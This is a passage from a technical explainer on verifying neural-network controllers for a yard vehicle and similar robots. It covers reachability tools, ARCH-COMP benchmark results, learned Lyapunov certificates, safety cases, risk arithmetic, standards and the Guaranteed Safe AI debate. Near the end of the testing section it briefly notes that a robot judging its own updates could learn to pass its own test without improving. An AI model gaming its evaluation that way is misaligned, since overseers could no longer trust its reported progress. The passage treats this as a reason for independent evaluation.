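| Time | Calculated speed (m/s) | True speed (m/s) | Calculated gap (m) | True gap (m) |
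|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5.37 to 5.66 | 5.41 to 5.60 | 7.31 to 7.54 | 7.32 to 7.53 |
| 0.5 s | 3.52 to 4.27 | 3.83 to 3.95 | 5.35 to 5.77 | 5.44 to 5.68 |
| 1 s | 1.38 to 3.68 | 2.49 to 2.57 | 3.42 to 4.54 | 3.87 to 4.09 |

After two seconds, the calculated box includes states in which the vehicle hits the person, so the proof fails. In fact, the vehicle never comes closer than 1 m to the person from any state in the starting box.

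Better tools carry formulas from step to step instead of plain ranges. When n₂ is zero, u = 2v − g + 1, so the next speed is 0.8v + 0.1g − 0.1. If v and g each have a range of 0.2, this formula gives a range of 0.18 for the next speed, so the uncertainty shrinks, as it does in reality. Treating u separately gives a range of 0.26.

This is harder when the sign of a neuron's input is undecided, as with n₂ in the first step. The tool must then either enclose the ReLU between straight lines, which adds some error, or treat the two cases separately. Thirty undecided neurons can produce about a billion cases. The tool can also split the starting box into smaller ones, which leave fewer neurons undecided, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in a reachability grid.

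### ACAS Xu

The best-known early test of such methods was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers compressed its table of advice, about two gigabytes in size, into 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a solver called Reluplex, which splits undecided neurons into active and inactive cases only when necessary. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

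A proof of this kind covers one piece of advice, but whether the aircraft stay apart depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft responds to each. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a closed-loop version of a related system, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous piece of advice, and issues new advice every second.

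In the test, the aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and descending at one of four speeds. It has to stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The tools proved that it does for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and refuted it for 25.5 and 28.5, assuming the pilot responds with a medium acceleration. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder, only the slowest descent passed. Each case took less than 0.4 seconds to check.

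The failures at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second do not show that the networks are bad. From some starting heights, even the strongest upward acceleration the test allows, a third of gravity, cannot keep the aircraft 100 feet apart, so no advice could have met the requirement. A violation is also not yet a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. The successful results are limited too, because the tools did not check every possible sequence of pilot responses.

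### What current tools can prove

VerticalCAS is one of 12 benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which tools run on the same hardware. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in the 2026 category for neural-network controllers. The benchmark systems have 2 to 12 state variables. The table shows how long three of the four tools took to prove that a controller met its requirement.

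| Benchmark | State variables | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
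| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of state variables. In the quadrotor benchmark, six of the twelve variables start at zero, and the other six vary by up to 0.4 in either direction. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a starting range a hundred times narrower. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour because it split the starting region into 1,024 boxes. The docking benchmark has four variables, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear requirement.

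Frequent commands also make a proof harder. In a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can compound over 500 steps, as they did in the hand calculation. CORA completed the proof only with each starting range reduced to 40 per cent of its original width.

Showing that a controller violates its requirement is usually quicker than verifying that it meets it, since one violating trajectory is enough. Three tools did this within seven seconds for the controller of a 12-variable aircraft model.

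The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solve essentially the same cases as in 2025, although some became faster. JuliaReach reduced its time on the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

Changing the training helped far more than that. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified that one about 180 times faster. An engineer who needs a proof should therefore plan for it before training the network.

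### Learning a certificate with the controller

Reachability proofs in the competition cover between 1 and 40 seconds. A Lyapunov function V, which decreases along every path, covers all future time, and a verifier only has to examine one step from each state. Certificate learning produces such a function in three stages:

1. **Training.** The designer trains the controller and V together and penalises sampled states from which V does not decrease. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic one, because joint training from random values often fails.
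2. **Counterexamples.** A search follows the gradient towards states where V increases most. The designer adds these states to the training data and continues training.
3. **Formal check.** A verifier calculates an upper limit on the change in V over each box of states. If the limit is not negative, it splits the box and tries again.

Only the formal check proves anything, because the search can miss a counterexample.

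If the check succeeds, every path that starts in the region where V is below some level ρ stays in it, so the region is a safe set if it contains no harmful state. For a barrier function, the conditions are instead that the function is positive at the starting states, is negative in the harmful set, and cannot fall below zero in any step from the safe set.

How the condition is stated affects how much a designer can certify. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box, then certified the largest region inside it bounded by a surface of constant V. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead requires that, for each state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state stays in the box.

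In the paper's example, two variables both shrink by 10 per cent at each step. With V = x₁² + x₂² and a box from −1 to 1 in each direction, the old method certifies a circle covering 79 per cent of the box, while the new one certifies the whole box. The gain is larger with more variables. In eight dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 1.6 per cent of the box.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on boxes of states instead of individual counterexamples. Training lowers the same upper bounds that the verifier later calculates, and splits boxes whose bounds are too high. For a drone with six state variables moving in a vertical plane, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for Yang and colleagues, and the certified region was 16 times larger.

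Other recent papers study systems of similar size. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extend a neural-network verifier to continuous-time systems and report that it is 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) still uses dReal, for a controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test their method on a pendulum and a vehicle following a path.

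### Verifying the estimator too

All these controllers receive the exact state. Yang and colleagues also verified controllers that receive only sensor readings, which they describe as a first for neural networks with formal guarantees. They trained an estimator, a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The estimator works like a Kalman filter, except that a neural network computes the correction from the innovation. The correction is zero by design whenever the innovation is zero, so an exact estimate stays exact.

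The proof treats the estimation error as part of the state, which doubles the number of variables. For a drone with four state variables, V has eight inputs. If V decreases to zero, the drone reaches its target height and the estimation error also falls to zero. The drone measured the distance to the ground along six simulated laser beams. Verification took 8.9 hours for the drone, compared with 94 seconds for a pendulum whose controller received only the angle.

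Shi and colleagues reduced the 8.9 hours to 0.8 and made the certified region 164 times larger. They had to give the verifier the boxes from training as a starting point, because otherwise it did not finish within 12 hours. It still examined about 2.7 billion boxes.

Based on the published volumes, the certified region fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box examined. This is less bad than it sounds, because in eight dimensions a box 43 per cent as wide in every direction would fill the same share. For the same reason, a region with 164 times the volume is less than twice as wide. The practical limit is the size of the original box, in which the drone is at most 10 cm from its target height and the height estimate is off by at most 5 cm.

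Yang and colleagues also assume noiseless sensors and no wind, so only the starting state is uncertain. Their proof therefore avoids most of the problems that make estimation difficult on a real robot. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes bounded disturbances but assumes the controller knows the exact state. According to the paper, V must then decrease under every allowed disturbance, which makes both training and verification much more demanding.

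*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) outlines a way to handle uncertain dynamics and sensor-only control together. The controller is a recurrent network whose internal memory replaces a separate estimator. The proof uses matrix inequalities that an optimiser can check, instead of splitting the state space into boxes.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the equations of motion the engineer supplied. On a level road, the two-neuron network stops the vehicle 1 m from the person. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, holding the vehicle still takes 0.5 m/s² of braking, which the network commands only when the gap has shrunk to 0.5 m. On a 10 per cent slope, the vehicle rolls right up to the person. The competition's unicycle benchmark includes an error in the acceleration, but of at most 0.0001.

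Three tools proved that the single-pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that update continuously, and the same network fails the requirement under that assumption. An engineer who changes the update rate after verification therefore needs a new proof.

**Camera images.** The verifier needs a formula for the sensor's reading in each state. For a laser beam pointing at flat ground, the reading is the sensor's height divided by the cosine of the beam's angle to the vertical. No such formula exists for a camera in a real yard, and Yang and colleagues leave images to future work. A perception contract, backed by tests, can be used instead of the formula.

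**Numerical precision.** A rounding error can turn a limit just below zero into one just above it. Careful tools round every range outward to allow for this. Even then, the proof covers only the network as the verifier computed it, not a version whose weights an engineer has compressed to fit a small onboard computer. Near the target, V decreases too little for the check to be reliable, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small region there. Their proof can show that the state gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

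**Errors in the verifier.** Yang and colleagues found that the verifier used for an earlier published result, on an aircraft model with six state variables, had skipped part of the region it was supposed to check. Shi and colleagues report that the earlier training method no longer worked on that model once the error was fixed. Using a second, independent verifier is a sensible precaution for any proof that people's safety depends on.

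**Large policies.** A vision-language-action model can have billions of parameters, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives it about 150,000 inputs. The competition's controllers have at most 12 inputs. Verifiers can handle large image networks, but mostly to show that small changes to one particular image do not alter the result. A closed-loop proof would have to cover every image the robot might record, and splitting the input space into boxes is infeasible with so many inputs.

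Nobody can verify such a policy this way today, so it still needs a safety filter. Verification is more useful for a learned backup controller, which current tools can check if it has only a few hundred neurons and a handful of state variables.

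## Writing the safety argument

Each method described so far shows that one part of the vehicle works under stated conditions. Before the vehicle drives near people, someone also has to show that the parts together make it safe enough. They do this in a safety case, a document that states one top claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions the evidence depends on. According to Hess and colleagues, two standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, require a safety case.

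### The claims and their evidence

The top claim for the yard vehicle might be that it severely injures someone at most once in a million hours of driving when it operates in the paved yard, in daylight, at up to 6 m/s, on gradients of up to 5 per cent and never on ice. The rate is only an example. An engineer can argue that a vehicle meets such a rate, but it is up to regulators, standards bodies and the people who will work near the vehicle to decide whether the rate is acceptable.

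Six smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the list of harms is complete | Hazard analysis, accident reports from similar vehicles | The yard and its use stay the same | Near-miss reports, a review after every change of use |
| Safe set: the vehicle can stop from every state in it | Stopping-distance proof, brake tests | At least 4 m/s² of braking on the worst slope | Hard test stop at the start of each shift |
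| Estimator: the gap is wrong by at most 0.3 m and the speed by at most 0.4 m/s | Comparison with an external measuring system | Same sensors, same mounting, similar weather | Innovation tests, comparison with a second sensor |
| Safety filter: it passes only commands that leave the vehicle able to stop | Proof, code review, tests with deliberately bad commands | The software matches the proof | Log of every override and every violated condition |
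| Fallback: full braking works when the main computer fails | Tests in which engineers switch parts off | The brakes have their own power and signal line | Self-test before driving |
| Timing: the brakes respond within 0.15 s of a measurement | Worst-case timing analysis, measured delays | No other program delays the safety filter | Timestamps, and a timer that brakes if a command is late |

The claims share numbers, so a change to one part can invalidate the argument for another. With the figures in the table, the vehicle needs 6.38 m to stop from 6 m/s. If a camera update lengthens the delay from 0.15 to 0.25 seconds, the vehicle needs another 0.64 m. If the safety filter still assumes the old delay, its proof is still correct but relies on a false assumption, and the vehicle can hit the person at up to 2.3 m/s.

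An assessor would probably object first to the hazard claim, because the vehicle needs 9 m rather than 6.38 m if people may walk towards it at 1.5 m/s. The simplest remedy is to change the top claim. At 5.5 m/s the vehicle needs just under 8 m, so that speed limit is enough wherever people first come into view at least 8 m ahead.

A check in service also has to reveal the problem early enough. Finding weak brakes during an emergency stop is too late, so the table includes a test stop at the start of each shift. Good records help with slower problems. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes recording the same items for each decision about a command: the observations, the proposed command, the estimated state, the limits in force, the evidence that the estimate was reliable, the decision and any fallback. From these records, an engineer can count how often the learned policy proposes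 something dangerous, a number used in the next calculation.

### A number for the risk

Hess and colleagues write the risk as a product of four factors:

risk = P(S|C) × P(C|E) × P(E|HB) × R(HB)

Read from right to left, the factors follow the course of an accident:

- **R(HB)** is how often hazardous behaviour occurs, per hour. For the yard vehicle, this is how often the policy fails to brake for a person in its path.
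- **P(E|HB)** is the probability that hazardous behaviour leads to a critical event. Here, the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set with the person still ahead.
- **P(C|E)** is the probability that the system cannot control the critical event, because the safety filter or the brakes fail to stop the vehicle in time.
- **P(S|C)** is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

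The result must not exceed an acceptance criterion, which Hess and colleagues say usually comes from the standards and regulations of the industry.

Suppose the policy issues 0.1 hazardous commands an hour, or one every ten hours. One in ten leads to a critical event, the safety filter and brakes fail in one critical event in 1,000, and one collision in ten causes severe harm. The risk is then

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per hour

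or one severe harm per million hours, which just meets the top claim.

Different parts of the design reduce different factors. Better training lowers R(HB), and keeping people away from the vehicle's route lowers P(E|HB). A lower speed or a soft bumper lowers P(S|C). The safety filter, estimator, fallback and timing all affect P(C|E), so the designer must divide the 0.001 among them. One possible division is 0.0005 for an estimation error above its limit, 0.0002 for weak brakes, 0.0002 for a late command and 0.0001 for a software mistake. The probability that at least one of these occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if they tend to occur together.

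An error bound therefore has to hold with very high probability. A conformal bound that holds with 95 per cent probability leaves a 0.05 probability of an error above it, which is 50 times the whole allowance. If every such error led to a collision, the vehicle would severely injure someone 50 times in a million hours.

### A fault that defeats both layers

The four numbers are correct only if each one is estimated over the cases that remain after the earlier factors are applied. In particular, P(C|E) is the safety filter's failure rate when the policy has gone wrong, which may differ from its overall failure rate.

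Suppose 1 per cent of the hazardous commands occur because the camera network has missed the person, and the safety filter gets its distances from the same network. In those cases the safety filter calculates that the way is clear and passes the command, so P(C|E) is 1. Over all critical events it becomes

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

and the vehicle severely injures someone about 11 times in a million hours instead of once. Improving the rest of the safety filter would hardly help. Even if it never failed for any other reason, the shared fault alone would cause 10 severe injuries in a million hours. To keep the total below two, the shared fault must account for no more than about 0.1 per cent of hazardous commands.

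The true figure is probably higher than 11 per million hours. A vehicle that has failed to detect a person does not slow down, so its mistakes are more likely to become critical events. If half of them do, instead of one in ten, the total is about 51. The 1 per cent figure is also optimistic. For duplicated hardware sensors, the method in IEC 61508 attributes roughly 1 to 10 per cent of failures to causes that affect both. If the policy and the safety filter share one camera network, and half of the hazardous commands come from failures to detect people, the total is about 500.

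Or, who heads the company STATE16, describes a similar chain of events in a warehouse. A robot's map is out of date, or a pallet is hidden from its sensors, so an aisle seems clear. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A check on the instruction finds nothing wrong, since moving to a pallet is harmless, and the low-level controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. The robot has no separate check that the map is reliable enough to act on, and Or wants one before every physical action.

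The remedy is to give the safety filter its own sensor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) states that if two redundant parts each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. A camera and a laser that each miss one person in 100 would then both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in fog, when both are blind, they miss the same person about once in 200 encounters, 50 times as often.

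For the yard vehicle, a laser scanner wired directly to the safety filter would be a good choice. The scanner can trigger a stop for a person without recognising one, so it needs no network trained on the camera's images. It should also have a separate computer, power supply and clock, and should not rely on the planner's map. Rain and dust will cause some unnecessary stops.

The safety argument needs a separate claim about tampering, because an attacker may disturb both sensors. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that a deliberate laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same perception failure.

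### What testing can add

Test driving can check the final risk figure directly, without the four factors, but it takes a very long time. If severe injuries occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in N hours is e^(−λN). This falls to 5 per cent when λN is about 3. So N hours without a severe injury show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about

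3/N

To support a claim that a vehicle causes at most one severe injury per million hours, the vehicle has to drive three million hours without severely injuring anyone. One vehicle driving day and night would need 342 years, and 100 vehicles each driving 2,000 hours a year would need 15. If one severe injury occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that automated cars would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving.

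Informal reasoning often overstates what such tests show. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" is accurate, but the confidence is only 63 per cent, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without one. At 95 per cent confidence, the test supports only the claim that the rate is below about three failures per million miles.

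Testing the factors separately is much faster. In 300 hours of driving with a human ready to brake, the policy should issue about 30 hazardous commands. If it issues 30, the true rate is probably between 0.07 and 0.14 an hour. The 3/N rule also works for counts, so 3,000 emergency stops without a failure would support the claim that P(C|E) is below 0.001. A team could stage that many stops with a dummy on a test track in a few months.

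However, the team decides when and where to place the dummy. If the policy mainly goes wrong at dusk and the tests take place at noon, the 3,000 stops don't measure P(C|E). It is more reliable to collect real hazardous commands and check, for each one, whether the safety filter's own sensor had detected the person. At 0.1 hazardous commands an hour, collecting 3,000 takes 30,000 hours, or one year with 15 vehicles, which is a hundredth of the three million hours. If the sensor had detected the person every time, the shared fault accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of hazardous commands.

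These hours count only while the conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them. Retraining the policy changes R(HB), and a new camera network changes nearly everything. The problem is greater for robots that retrain themselves. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires an evaluator outside the robot, with tests that the robot cannot read, train on or modify. A robot that judged its own updates could learn to pass its own test without getting better.

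### What the rules ask for

The main documents differ in scope and legal force:

| Document | Covers | What it adds to the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic safety systems in any industry | Levels of required reliability; recommends formal proofs, especially at the higher levels |
| ISO 13849 (2023) | Control systems of machines | Performance levels for safety functions |
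| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Requirements specific to robots |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles | Hazards that arise without any fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Supervision that keeps the AI within set limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety in any industry | Guidance on monitoring and intervention |
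| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | Binding requirements, due to apply from January 2027 |

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives advice but doesn't set requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. Standards bodies revise these documents regularly, so an engineer should check for newer editions before citing one in a safety case, particularly IEC 61508, whose listed edition is 16 years old.

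The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning. Designers therefore have a practical reason to let an analysed safety filter, rather than the learned policy, carry out the safety function. This approach helps less if the filter depends on a learned camera network. It is also unclear whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving.

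No single document covers the yard vehicle completely. The two road-vehicle documents do not formally apply because it is a machine. ISO 21448, however, deals with its most likely problem, a missed person. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 mainly concern faults. A safety function at level 2 of IEC 61508 has fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in a million hours. If the vehicle tests its safety filter once a day, the probability that the hardware has failed when a critical event occurs is about 0.00001, or 1 per cent of the 0.001 allowance. Most of the allowance is therefore left for perception errors and wrong assumptions, which the reliability level does not quantify.

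Hess and colleagues consider safety filters a good match for ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469, because all three call for some form of monitoring and intervention. But TR 5469 does not analyse particular kinds of safety filter, so a designer who uses a barrier function still has to convince the assessor that its safety proof is valid evidence.

### The dispute over model-based guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much of a safety case can rest on such proofs, both for robots and for AI systems more broadly. Dalrymple and colleagues want every AI system above some level of risk to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the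 model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the yard vehicle, the world model is the equations of motion with their disturbance limits, and the specification is that the vehicle stays out of the harmful set.

They first argue that testing is weak evidence of safety, because a tester who finds no failure may have missed one, and test results carry over only to similar conditions. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

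Critics reply that a proof is about the model, and that the hard part is making the model match the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a system could hardly measure its surroundings accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Dickson's robotics example is the lander of the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed, but none that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

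*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it includes everything that might really happen. The yard vehicle's model, for example, states that the brakes will deliver at least 4 m/s², rather than predicting how hard they will work on a given day. If that minimum is correct, the proof holds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. The model would allow a range of behaviour rather than predict what a person will do, and the verifier would have to prove safety for all of it. However, a wide enough range can leave the machine unable to do anything useful, like the robot that stands still in a busy passage.

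Defenders also cite a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but modelling it with three extra simulated springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. The example supports the critics at least as much, because nobody has proven a limit on the springs' error. The proposed answer is to monitor the robot and switch to a backup controller if the real data deviate from the model.

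Monitoring is useful even when a robot's safety case includes proofs, because the proofs all have conditions and monitoring lets the vehicle detect when one no longer holds. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", which suggests certainty, but a weak objection to the method. Some of the disagreement is about what advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI claim. Dickson writes that they expect proofs of a 0 per cent failure rate, while Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow a probability of harm.

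Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a model that may be wrong. If the probability of a model error is at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second, a million hours contain 36 billion steps. A vehicle that relied on its model at every step would therefore have to average less than one harmful model error in 36 billion steps, which nobody can show by measurement. In the risk product, however, the model matters only during critical events. A stop takes about 20 steps, so an error rate of at most one in 20,000 steps keeps the risk of a model error during a stop within the allowance of 0.001. But model errors may be more common during critical events, because both may have the same cause, such as oil on the ground.

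Another criticism is that proofs may cover only short periods. Defenders point to the Simplex architecture, whose check looks only a step or two ahead. This limit matters less for a machine that can stop, but it remains a serious problem for an aircraft, which has to keep flying for some time before it is safe.

In the discussion of Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, argues that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems to be verifiable. The two navigation controllers in the verification competition support this, since the one with suitable training was far easier to verify. Omohundro also argues that the fundamental laws behind everyday events are completely known. Another participant objects that engineers seldom derive their models from those laws, and instead fit application-specific approximations to measurements and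 overbuild to allow for the remaining error. The objection holds for the yard vehicle, whose 4 m/s² figure comes from brake tests and an allowance for wear.

Another objection in that discussion is that safety is hard to specify. One participant writes that it is feasible to prove that a program does what its designer wants, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a list of everything it might harm. One such harm is the load of boxes falling on the person during an emergency stop. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended, but they say engineers routinely write them for tasks such as collision avoidance.

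Even some critics of formal verification want more of it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

Hess and colleagues favour safety filters but list the limits of their own approach. Besides the reliance on a correct hazard list and the difficulty of computing safe sets for complicated machines, they name these:

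- In theory a safety filter reduces P(C|E) to zero. That requires complete knowledge of the possible states, commands and disturbances, together with accurate measurements. In practice it can only lower the probability.
- Disturbances may be partly unknown or change over time, and objects can be hidden from the sensors.
- Engineers often derive the safe set from noisy data, so its boundary is itself uncertain.
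- They expect safety filters to reduce testing, but nobody has yet measured by how much. It is also still open whether one proof can replace tests of a whole class of similar scenarios.

The accidents described earlier mostly support the critics' view of where the difficulty lies. The Cruise car's software had the wrong location for the pedestrian. Boeing made its assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds explicit, as the advocates ask, but the assumption was still wrong, and writing an assumption down helps only if someone then tests it.

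For a vehicle in a fenced yard, the advocates nevertheless have the better argument on the hazards the designer has listed. The proof replaces one quantity that takes three million hours to measure with several, such as braking, delay and estimation error, that a team can measure in weeks or months. It does not cover hazards missing from the list. If the 15 vehicles drive their 30,000 hours without any unexpected kind of severe injury, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of one such injury in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the rate in the top claim. To support that claim, the designer also needs accident records from similar vehicles, near-miss reports and a lower speed, which makes most collisions less severe whatever their cause.
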